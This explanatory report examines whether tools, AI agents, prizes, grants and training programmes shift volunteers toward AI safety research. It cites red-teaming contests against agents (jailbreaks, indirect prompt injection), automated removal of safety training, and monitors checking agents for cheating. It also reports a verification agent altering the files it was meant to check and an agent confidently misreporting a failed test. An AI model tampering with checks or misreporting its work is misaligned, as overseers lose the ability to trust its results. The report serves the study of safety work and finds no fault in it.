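If many volunteers tinker because it takes few resources and gives quick results, a tool that makes another kind of work easier should attract people to that work. Something like this has probably happened at least three times in open AI communities. It is harder to tell whether it has happened for safety research.

### Three cases of rapid growth

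| What became easier | What researchers counted | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making and customising images | Diffusion models' share of hub downloads | Under 1% | About 20% a year later | Over 20 times |
| Recording and sharing robot data | Robotics datasets on Hugging Face | 1,145 (2024) | 26,991 (2025) | 24 times |
| Safety removal | New original models a month | About 89 | About 338 | 3.8 times |

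The image figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which counts diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion and most other image generators of the time. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, and people soon built libraries of artistic styles for it. Adapters needed so little computing power that someone with one graphics card could join in. But the model was also new and made much better pictures than earlier public models, so many people may have been drawn by the pictures rather than the adapters. ChatGPT appeared that November and drew attention to generative AI in general. Diffusion models have kept a share of about 19–20% every year since, so the interest has lasted.

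Academics moved in the same direction. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) sorted 80,814 papers from five AI conferences by keyword. Papers on diffusion models rose from about 128 in 2022 to 757 in 2023, or from 1.5% to 6.2% of all accepted papers. An influential paper on the method had appeared in 2020, so researchers knew about it for some time before most of them took it up. A good public model probably helped, though by then companies' closed image generators had also shown how well the method worked.

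In robotics, software, hardware and a large company's promotion all arrived at about the same time. Hugging Face develops LeRobot, a free library of models, datasets and tools for training robots, and its GitHub stars nearly tripled in a year. The company also bought Pollen Robotics and began selling open-source robots to laboratories and hobbyists. The hub's overall growth explains little of the increase, because the total number of datasets only about doubled.

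The number of robotics datasets probably grew faster than the hours people spent on them. The RoboMIND dataset contains over 107,000 recorded movements across 479 tasks, while a hobbyist's dataset might contain only a few attempts at picking up a cup. The figures also don't show that anyone gave up other work for robotics. Many contributors may have been robot builders who had never used the hub before.

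10a Labs found that people published safety-removed models almost four times as fast after a developer automated the process. The comparison covers 22 months before automation but only four and a half after it, so some of the rise could be a burst of curiosity that later faded. The growing choice of open-weight models to modify could also have contributed. Still, of the three cases, this one comes closest to showing the effect of ease alone, because nobody needed new hardware and many people already wanted these models.

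All three kinds of work also give quick results. Interpretability often doesn't, so a good tool might do less to attract people to it.

### Did interpretability releases have a similar effect?

Academic interest in interpretability has grown. Khanbayov and Kurban found 13 papers from 2023, 27 from 2024 and 100 from 2025 on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the specific steps a model carries out internally. The topic's share of all accepted papers rose from about 0.1% to 0.5%.

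The timing fits some tool releases better than others:

- EleutherAI released Pythia in December 2022. The number of papers was still small two years later.
- Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, its first large set of ready-made sparse autoencoders, in mid-2024. NNsight and NDIF, which give researchers remote access to large models' internals, appeared at about the same time. Researchers could have used any of these for papers published in 2025.
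- Anthropic released its circuit-tracing software on 29 May 2025. By then, the deadlines for all five of that year's conferences had passed, so the software can't have caused the increase in 2025.

Khanbayov and Kurban instead credit demand, arguing that people feel more pressure to understand language models as the models grow larger and more important. They didn't test this explanation, but their other figures suggest that interpretability tools aren't needed to explain such fast growth. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability grew 3.7-fold, compared with 4.6-fold for reasoning, 4.4-fold for models that look up documents and 3.8-fold for an alternative to the usual language-model design. These topics all come from a list of fast-growing ones, so they don't show how fast a typical topic grew, but interpretability doesn't stand out among them.

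Some of the growth may also come from researchers using a new name for work they already did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the term "mechanistic interpretability" became established as scattered research communities came together under it. Sparse autoencoders, for example, build on decades of earlier work. A researcher who published on the same questions in 2022 and 2025 might have used the term only in the later paper.

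The counts don't show which tools each paper used. A better test would compare models whose features have been released to similar models whose features haven't. It would also need to count total papers, because researchers may only be switching models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers on one model rise from 10 to 40 per year after someone releases its features, while papers on similar models fall from 50 to 30. The first model gains 30 papers, but the total rises only from 60 to 70, so most of the gain would come from researchers who switched models.

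The clearest numbers for circuit tracing measure usage. Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that people had generated almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia about two weeks after the release. The site had also recently handled a record 100,000 automated requests in a day. These figures show that people tried the tools, but not how many started projects, because one researcher's program can make thousands of requests and a visitor can make a graph out of curiosity. The growth in SAELens downloads has the same limitation.

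There is better evidence that the release changed what existing researchers did. Two months later, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint study of circuit tracing. The newsletter *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes how four teams divided the work of training and comparing eleven designs for one of the method's main components. All five organisations already worked on interpretability, so the collaboration moved effort within the field and brought in few people from outside it. The newsletter also advertised a paid fellowship open to beginners, so tools weren't the only change for newcomers that summer.

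Some newcomers have built on the tools. The newsletter *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents four community projects. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, applied a method from biology to find recurring patterns in circuit-tracing graphs. Zach Goldfine, while still taking an interpretability course, wrote software for repeating published experiments on other models and used it to draft a replication of an Anthropic study on six open-weight models. Both projects would have been hard without public models and tools. But newsletters tend to feature people who succeeded, and four projects can't show whether the number of newcomers has risen.

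Comparing the periods before and after a release is also becoming harder. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists new tools or features in every month from April to August 2026. If more newcomers had arrived that summer, researchers would struggle to tell which release had attracted them.

### The cost of studying large models

Researchers haven't always studied better open-weight models when they became available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. Much more capable open-weight models were available for part of that period.

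Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute researchers' use of small models to engineering and computing costs. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory at 16 bits per parameter, which exceeds the capacity of twelve 80-gigabyte cards. Researchers have to split the model between machines and make the experiment work across all of them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had built NNsight and NDIF to solve this problem, so they had a reason to emphasise it. Some researchers may prefer small models anyway, because these models are simpler and other people have already explained parts of them.

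The survey is from 2024, and access has since improved. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the most advanced. It also says there is still little research on safeguards designed for open-weight models, such as training that makes a model's safety behavior harder to remove. Access to the weights has allowed outsiders to do this research, but has not been enough to get many of them to do it.

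Public programmes make computing cheaper for some people. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that a US government programme has given more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students access to computing, data and training since 2024. The programme supports AI research in general. Three of the five projects that NSF highlights are about crop pests, cancer treatment and untying virtual knots. A fourth looks for ways to make coding assistants insert malicious code, and the fifth is NDIF. Cheaper computing helps people do what they already wanted to do, which is often neither safety research nor tinkering with chatbots. NSF doesn't say how many people use NDIF or how many papers relied on it.

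### Permission to test closed models

The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, so anyone who wants to test the most capable systems has to use a company's service and accept its terms. These services hide a model's internals, as NDIF points out, so they allow red teaming and evaluation but little interpretability research.

Even ordinary red teaming can break an AI service's rules. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), companies often say they support independent research but don't explain which tests they allow. OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely, but many researchers still hesitated to test its models because they couldn't know in advance what it would tolerate.

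Midjourney, an image-generation company, went further by adding penalties to its terms, including account suspension and legal action, after an artist's tests showed that its model could reproduce copyrighted pictures. It warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Volunteers usually have to judge for themselves how serious such a threat is, without the lawyers that a university may have.

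*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies protect people who test their models in good faith and report faults responsibly. Companies would promise not to sue these testers (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for the tests (a technical safe harbour). The second promise matters because losing an account can end a project even if nobody goes to court.

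Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could pose as a researcher. Companies could address this by letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or by offering a fair appeal after a suspension. But vetting through universities would do little for hobbyists, who are the least likely to belong to an institution.

A follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrows more from software security. It recommends standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared way to send each report to every company it affects. Sharing reports would save volunteers a lot of work, because a prompt that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's.

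Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered to pay selected outsiders who find jailbreaks. These programmes are narrower than a safe harbour because they permit only the kinds of test they list. Someone who wanted to study how a chatbot treats suicidal users, for example, might still have no protection.

It is unclear how much testing these rules prevent. Researchers who decide not to start a project leave no record, and a volunteer who fears a ban can test an open-weight model instead. A company could learn more by announcing a safe harbour for one of its models and counting the reports from new testers.

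### Do AI agents make safety research cheaper?

Coding agents could matter more than any single tool, because they can install software, write experiments and run them overnight. Lin, Chanin and Hanna say starting an interpretability project now often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". Goldfine's software, for example, includes a ready-made prompt for an agent to repeat a published experiment on a small model and submit the result.

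But agents also make it easier to tinker with models. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested whether agents could improve language models through further training. On narrow targets, such as teaching a model to use software tools correctly, agents have beaten expert human teams while using far less computing power. If agents reduce the effort of tinkering and safety research equally, volunteers would have no new reason to switch.

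Some safety research has a clear score to improve, and there agents do very well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten faults to reduce in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The experiment worked like this:

1. Agents surveyed earlier research on the fault.
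2. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, and a separate AI system checked its code for cheating.
3. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics card.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and checked that it hadn't become much less capable.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again.

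For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a safety benchmark the agents had never seen. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding graphics cards, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960. The human researchers earned $150 an hour and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, so one idea could cost up to $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. For each one, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But a volunteer with a few hundred dollars mainly needs to know whether agents can find a useful method, and they can. Using agents this way still depends on people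 to build good tests. When agents tried to improve only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others.

Interpretability is harder to score. Chanin (2026), in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, avoided this problem by using an artificial model whose 16,000 features were known in advance. The score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of a feature's appearances that the sparse autoencoder detected with the share of its detections that were correct. Each test took about 20 minutes on one graphics card. Claude raised the score from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, and to 0.97 within another day with a few suggestions from Chanin. One of Claude's ideas came from a 2010 paper Chanin had never heard of.

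Real language models don't come with a list of correct features. When Chanin tried the improvements on them, the results were mixed, and one of the most promising ideas seemed to fail at its original setting. Properly checking a single change can cost more than $1,000 in computing, which is too much for most independent researchers. The agent made it easy to produce ideas, but testing them was as expensive as before. The agent also made mistakes that a volunteer might miss. In one experiment, a bug meant that the code tested nothing, but Claude confidently concluded that the idea had failed.

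An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect volunteers' choices. Suppose a fine-tune takes 10 hours to make and 1 hour to check, while an interpretability project takes 10 hours to do and 10 to check. An agent then does 90% of the work before checking in each project, but none of the checking.

| | Hours without an agent | Hours with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 10 + 1 = 11 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
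| Interpretability project | 10 + 10 = 20 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Interpretability compared with fine-tuning | 1.8 times as long | 5.5 times as long |

Interpretability now takes much less time than it did, but fine-tuning takes even less. A volunteer put off by the 20 hours an interpretability project used to take may now start one, but someone choosing between the two has more reason than before to fine-tune. If the agent also did 90% of the checking, interpretability would again take 1.8 times as long as fine-tuning.

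Researchers are trying to automate the checking too. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent that checks interpretability research by running its code instead of relying on the written account. During development, its makers found that it might alter the files it was supposed to check, so they restricted its access. They also added a second agent to confirm that the first hadn't invented its results. Volunteers could use a system like this on their own work, though someone would still have to check that the system was working properly.

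Interpretability agents can be just as difficult to judge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested a system that designs its own experiments to explain what parts of a model do. Its explanations seemed about as good as those published by human experts. But the researchers concluded that agreement with published explanations is a poor test. A published explanation could be incomplete, for instance, or an agent could remember it from its training data.

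Agents' usefulness also depends on the type of safety research. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an essay from January 2026, argues that they help most with experiments and least with conceptual work, such as deciding what it would mean for a model to be honest. Its author thinks most safety research is experimental enough to benefit a lot, and calls the previous six months a "step-change". *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) found in two case studies that agents couldn't yet carry out open-ended projects alone, but agents are improving quickly, so this may already be out of date. None of these studies gave the same agents matching tinkering and interpretability tasks, so the difference in savings remains uncertain.

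Agents also make it harder to measure any shift towards safety research. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents produced 117 machine-learning papers for roughly $9 each. About a fifth of the papers by the best agent, Claude Code, scored high enough for acceptance at a leading conference. If many people start publishing papers like these, counts of safety papers will become a poor guide to human effort, as counts of repositories already are.

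## Do prizes, grants and training programmes shift what people work on?

Prizes, grants and training places make safety research more rewarding for volunteers, whereas better tools make it easier. Contests have produced test data cheaply and drawn in some people with no background in the field. It is much less clear how many people training programmes have moved into safety research, because the programmes mostly select applicants who already want to do it.

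### What safety contests have produced

The Inverse Scaling Prize, held in 2022, asked the public for tasks that language models do worse as they get larger. One winning task asks a model to repeat a sentence that contains a typing error. Small models usually copy the error, while larger ones more often correct it. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, explain how the contest worked:

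1. Entrants wrote at least 300 questions with answers, and plotted how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on them.
2. The organisers repeated the test on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to check that the pattern wasn't a quirk of one model family.
3. Entrants in the first round received reviews and results, and could submit an improved version in the second.
4. Paid workers checked a sample of the answers in each winning task.

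The contest received 99 submissions over two rounds, and 11 won $5,000 each. The organisers had also offered five prizes of $20,000 and one of $100,000, but no entry met the criteria for these, so they paid out $55,000 of a possible $250,000. The winners became co-authors of the paper.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tried the 11 tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computing power and found that several of the trends reversed. The datasets were still useful because they showed that a trend in smaller models can be a poor guide to larger ones.

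In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that runs on many home computers, and invited researchers, developers and hobbyists to compete for prizes by finding faults in it. The prize fund was $500,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming*. Teams of up to five people had 21 days to enter, and ten would win $50,000 each, according to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition*.

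The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a German research centre, reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked entries. Six hundred teams of five would include only 3,000 people, so many participants probably signed up without submitting anything.

The safety evaluation competition on OpenAI's gpt-oss offered ten prizes and drew about 600 entries, so the average return was roughly $830 a team. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by ndurner, one of the entrants, describes a closing symposium at which 15 teams presented their work. One team combined red teaming with interpretability by checking the model's activations to explain a fault it had found. The same fault appeared in one of OpenAI's closed models.

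The Arena, a website where people compete to make AI agents break their rules, has drawn the most participants. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs it with money from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded over 62,000 times. The organisers turned 4,700 of the successes into a benchmark.

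A later contest was about hidden instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 464 participants and 8,648 successful attacks, from which they built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

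The table divides each contest's prize money by the number of results it produced. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran SafeBench to encourage new safety benchmarks.

| Contest | Prize money | Entrants | Main output | Prize money per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $55,000 paid | 99 submissions | 11 datasets | $5,000 |
| SafeBench | $250,000 | – | 8 winning benchmarks | about $31,000 |
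| Arena, spring 2025 | $171,800 | almost 2,000 people | 4,700 benchmark items | $37 |
| OpenAI on Kaggle | $500,000 | over 600 teams | 10 winning reports | $50,000 |
| Arena, hidden instructions | $40,000 | 464 people | 2,679 benchmark items | $15 |

A dataset with thousands of questions is worth more than one benchmark item, so these figures aren't a basis for ranking the contests. They also leave out the cost of staff, judges and running the models.

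Contests appear to cost less per successful attack than hired experts. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a study in which seven professional red-teamers spent 144 hours testing models, at a cost of about $20,000. They found 386 successful attacks, at about $52 each, compared with $3 to $5 in prize money per success in the Arena contests. But the models and tasks were different, and the cost of the experts probably included the recruiting company's fee.

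Part of the saving comes from unpaid time. In the spring 2025 contest, participants made about 900 attempts each on average. If an attempt took one minute, they would have spent a total of 30,000 hours, and the prizes would have paid them less than $6 an hour. The prize money was also concentrated, with 31% of the pool, or about $53,700, going to the top ten red-teamers on Gray Swan's list. They won between $2,555 and $9,262 each. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

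Much of what participants find isn't available to other volunteers. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software and 95 attacks on an open-weight model, but gave the complete data to British and American government institutes. Each sponsoring company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Restricting access is reasonable because publishing thousands of working attacks would help criminals, but it means companies receive much of the benefit of the volunteers' work. The Inverse Scaling Prize, by contrast, released its winning datasets under an open licence.

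### Do larger prizes attract more people?

In capability research, the ARC Prize rewards programs that solve ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the first contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 and attracted 913 teams, while the 2024 contest offered over $1 million and attracted 1,430. The prize money grew more than fiftyfold but the number of teams grew by only 57%, although the puzzles had also become better known and AI methods had changed.

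In the Arena contests, by contrast, the prize fund and the number of participants both fell by 77% between the spring 2025 contest and the later one on hidden instructions, so the fund was about $86 per participant in each. But the later contest was also shorter and more specialised, so the smaller prize fund may not explain the fall in participation.

OpenAI's Kaggle challenge attracted about 40% as many teams as the 2025 ARC Prize, which had 1,455, though it offered half as much money and lasted three weeks instead of seven months. Safety contests can evidently attract many teams, at least when a well-known company runs one alongside a new model. Comparing the number of entries would be misleading, because OpenAI allowed only one per team, while *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 15,154 entries, or about ten per team.

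Entrants can also expect to win less than the headline prize fund suggests. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) shows that $700,000 of the $1 million was for a score of 85%, but the winning team scored 24%. The guaranteed prizes came to $125,000.

ARC's organisers have some direct evidence that a prize changed what people worked on. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) says that seven well-funded start-ups told the organisers they had shifted their priorities to the puzzles. Paper submissions to the contest rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025. None of the safety contests appears to have asked entrants what they would otherwise have worked on.

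The best evidence that such programmes draw people into safety work is anecdotal. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at getting models to break their rules. Red teaming is probably easier for outsiders to enter than most safety research, because people with no technical training can try it immediately and see at once whether an attempt worked.

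Agents now do much of what chatbots used to do, and testing them takes more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but he believes it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people engaged. In October 2026 Gray Swan launched its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes. It also added certificates, beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, and a way for top performers to get invited to test real products.

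### What prizes suit

Interpretability contests have been smaller, and few people have solved the hardest problems. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published three models with hidden behaviours, each triggered by a particular input, and challenged people to find the inputs. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that about 15 people solved the warm-up puzzle, three fully solved the first model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

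MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes an earlier academic contest that offered $1,000 for finding each of four faults researchers had hidden in an image model. Five entries succeeded, and two of them found all four faults. Contests like these produce evidence about which methods work, but they seem to depend on people who already have the skills.

*AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) argues that a prize works best when nobody can predict who will win and judges can easily check the answer. Red teaming meets both conditions, because a program can often check whether an agent took a forbidden action. A general solution to alignment doesn't, because experts would disagree about whether someone had found one. Prizes are therefore likely to draw people towards safety problems with clear scores, which may not be the most important ones.

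Prizes can also make people less willing to share. A team that publishes a promising idea during a contest helps its rivals, so teams may keep their ideas private and waste time duplicating each other's work. ARC Prize reports that MindsAI, a leading team in 2024, chose not to publish its solution that year. It shared its work in 2025, when it came third. The Inverse Scaling Prize reduced this problem by giving feedback between rounds, and OscarD suggests paying smaller prizes for partial results that teams agree to share.

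A commenter on OscarD's essay doubts that a large prize fund matters much. He thinks a blog's book-review contest is very good at finding talented writers, and he found essay contests with large prizes less successful. He says organisers should put more effort into finding entrants and giving fast feedback. An early contest for alignment research gives his view some support. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano report in *AI alignment prize winners and next round* that they received more than 40 entries when they had planned to award only $5,000, and that they tripled the total after seeing the entries.

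### Training programmes and their graduates

Contests reward finished work, while training programmes try to prepare people for a longer period of research. Beginners can start with online courses from BlueDot Impact or programming lessons from ARENA, then look for a mentor through SPAR, a part-time remote programme. Apart Research runs weekend hackathons that are open to anyone. In its *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), participants spend 11–13 December working on ways to tell rogue AI agents from agents that a person is steering. Each team submits a short report, which it can then publish.

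MATS is much more selective. It pays about 120 people at a time to spend several months on safety research with experienced mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows what happened to the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36% |
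| Waiting list | 63 | 3% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 878 completed applications three rounds earlier, so applications have grown 2.5-fold. EleutherAI's unpaid summer programme also had far more applicants than places, so stipends can't be the only attraction.

Many MATS graduates publish research. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracks papers by people from several rounds of the programme. Of the 199 people whose last round was one of the six earliest in the data, 146 (73%) had at least one publication. Only 12 of the 87 from the most recent round did, but they'd had about six months to write one.

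Most MATS graduates who report on their careers are still working on safety. *Apply to MATS 9.0* says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 are working on AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports an earlier survey in which 78% of respondents were working on alignment or closely related research. But only 72 people answered, or 46% of those who had taken part in the programme. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

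A survey from late 2025 is harder to use because its categories are too loose to show where graduates went. By MATS's figures for each round, about 95% of the 106 respondents worked at AI safety organisations and about 81% at leading AI companies, so at least three-quarters must be counted in both groups. Graduates who have stayed in the field are also more likely to answer such a survey.

### What did the programmes cause?

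Even if a high share of a programme's graduates work in safety, that doesn't show the programme put them there. People apply to MATS because they are interested in safety, and MATS picks those who seem most likely to succeed. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about a quarter, had applied before. People who reapply after a rejection would probably keep looking for a way into the field anyway.

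Applications also help predict who will publish. Given one graduate who later published and one who didn't, a statistical model based on their applications would pick the right one about 72–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MATS tested the model on the same small groups it used to fit it, so its real accuracy is likely to be lower. Even so, some of the difference between graduates existed before they started the programme.

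The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports what 63 participants said they might have done instead of the programme. About 24% mentioned doing alignment research alone, without a mentor, and 21% mentioned working at a technology company on something other than alignment. Participants could give several answers, so the two groups may overlap. Their answers suggest that the programme mainly changed how well or how quickly the first group did safety research, and came closer to shifting the second group's effort into it.

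In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, about 10% of respondents said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. In answer to another question, 8% thought it had made their publication much better. In the 2025 survey, graduates most often credited MATS with improving their research skills (32 people) and strengthening their CVs (30). These benefits are plausible, but people can't easily judge how their careers would have gone without a programme they chose and enjoyed.

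*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a review of 17 such programmes, found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. According to the review, the programmes could already run a better test, because they score their applicants and have contact details for the people they narrowly rejected.

MATS could compare the 126 people who received offers in 2026 with the 63 on the waiting list, leaving out anyone who later got a place. If, as a hypothetical example, 80% of the first group and 60% of the second were working on safety two years later, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points, or about 25 people. Simply counting the graduates working on safety would give 101. With groups this small, the true effect could be anywhere from about 6 to 34 points. The people with offers were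 also slightly stronger applicants, so the comparison would probably still overstate the programme's effect.

A comparison like this would also miss effects on rejected applicants. Some may have learned about the field while preparing their applications, and others may have been discouraged and gone back to fine-tuning models or to ordinary software jobs.

### Grants, and what happens when they stop

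Grants for open tools support work that contests reward poorly, such as fixing bugs and keeping a library compatible with new models. These grants can also be small. TransformerLens's maintainer asked for $5,000 a month, which the prize fund for OpenAI's Kaggle challenge would have covered for eight years.

Research grants more often go to people who already have a research post. According to Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, the Alignment Project, an international funding coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute, chose four Canadian researchers for support. Two of them are Amii fellows, and the announcement covers two of their projects. This money may draw established academics into safety research, but it is unlikely to affect hobbyists much.

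There is little evidence on what happens to open safety tools when their funding ends. TransformerLens changed maintainers soon after the period that its 2025 funding covered, though money may not have been the reason. The library survived, but a project with nobody ready to take over might not have.

Funders can also shut down, as the charitable Future Fund did after announcing an AI contest. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes a successor contest that awarded $225,000 to six essays in 2023. Another donor can replace a prize like this after several months with little harm. The same gap could be much worse for a software project, because users need fixes as soon as something breaks and the maintainer may take another job before funding resumes.

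### Payments for other kinds of work

People can also earn money by tinkering with what models can do. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lets users post "bounties", paid requests for a model or picture. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 2,984 were for adapters and 1,475 were for pictures.

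Nearly half of the requests involved adult content, and that share grew over time. The researchers also found 323 requests for images or models of real people, 289 of them women. Civitai banned such requests in August 2024, but some still appeared. About 20% of requesters posted roughly half of the requests, so a small group of customers had a lot of influence over what the market paid for.

The payments were small, averaging $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for others. They were made in a site currency that users buy with real money. Payments totalled about $27,000 over 15 months, less than a sixth of the prize fund for one Arena contest. Ghosh and colleagues consider this total a lower bound because some customers arranged extra payments in the comments.

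Bounties can explain only a small part of the work on Civitai. Even if every bounty request for an adapter had produced one, those adapters would make up only about 1% of the 225,000 or more that the site held by late 2024. Someone who spent an hour on a typical request would have earned less than the US minimum wage. The money probably has more effect on which adapters people make than on whether they make any.

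Makers can also receive the site's currency without answering a request. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that almost half of the 2,804 people who had uploaded models tagged "celebrity" had uploaded only one, so uploading was probably not a business for many of them.

Commissions and jobs are worth much more than bounties. Some hobbyists sell custom models to businesses, and Stability AI hired most of the people who built image models at EleutherAI. Nobody seems to have measured how many hobbyists get work through a popular model, or how many choose projects in the hope of getting it.

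Safety work can lead to jobs too. Gray Swan recruits testers from its contests, and MATS says more than 200 of its graduates work at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. These routes mostly reward people who get through a difficult selection process, whereas a hobbyist with a popular fine-tune can attract an employer without applying for anything.

### Does payment weaken unpaid motivation?

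Payment can weaken people's motives for doing work they used to do for free, an effect called crowding out. A red-teamer who used to test models for fun might start to see it as a badly paid job and stop when the prizes end. But payment can also let people do more of the work they already care about by giving them time for it.

Some people in interpretability didn't need the money on offer. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved two puzzles about small models, then asked for the $1,500 prize to go to a charity that supports AI safety. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from former participants, which suggests those participants thought people would still come for less. But both cases involve people who could afford to turn money down. OscarD notes that others may be too poor to spend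 months on a project that might not win a prize.

The case for payment is strongest for long projects such as those at EleutherAI, which struggled to keep people while it relied on volunteers. TransformerLens's maintainer kept helping users for free even with the prospect of a grant.

The Arena is the most likely place to find crowding out, because it has offered cash prizes since 2024 and now has to work to keep its members interested. Fredrikson attributes this difficulty to harder tests, which seems at least as plausible. To separate the two explanations, Gray Swan could offer prizes to a random half of its new members for a few months, then stop and compare how much unpaid testing each half did afterwards. If the paid half did less, payment probably weakened their interest. None of the contests or programmes described here has published a test like this.

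Crowding out probably also matters less for some kinds of work than others. Prizes could reduce the enjoyment that volunteers already get from red teaming or studying models. Paying people to maintain software or repeat experiments puts less unpaid effort at risk, because few volunteers do those tasks for fun.

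## Do community norms and platform rules produce safety work?

Community norms and platform rules could affect everyone who uploads a model, whereas contests and training programmes reach a few thousand people at a time. So far, the norms and rules seem to have led people to write about risks more than to test for them, and much of the writing is copied.

### What people write in model cards

The model card is the best-measured norm. Hugging Face's template includes a section on bias, risks and limitations, but nobody has to fill it in. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on topics such as risks, bias and misuse.

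| Cards | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| With a section about risks | 64,116 | 13.9% |
| With the template's section left unfilled | 52,983 | 11.5% |
| With real content about risks | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| With unique content, counting each copied text once | 2,672 | 0.6% |

Rao and colleagues report that 96% of the risk sections are duplicates, but that figure includes the blank templates. Among sections with real content, about 72% are copies. Copying can be reasonable, since a quantized model probably has most of its parent's faults. But it takes no new safety work, and a copied section will miss any fault that the conversion introduced, such as weakened refusals.

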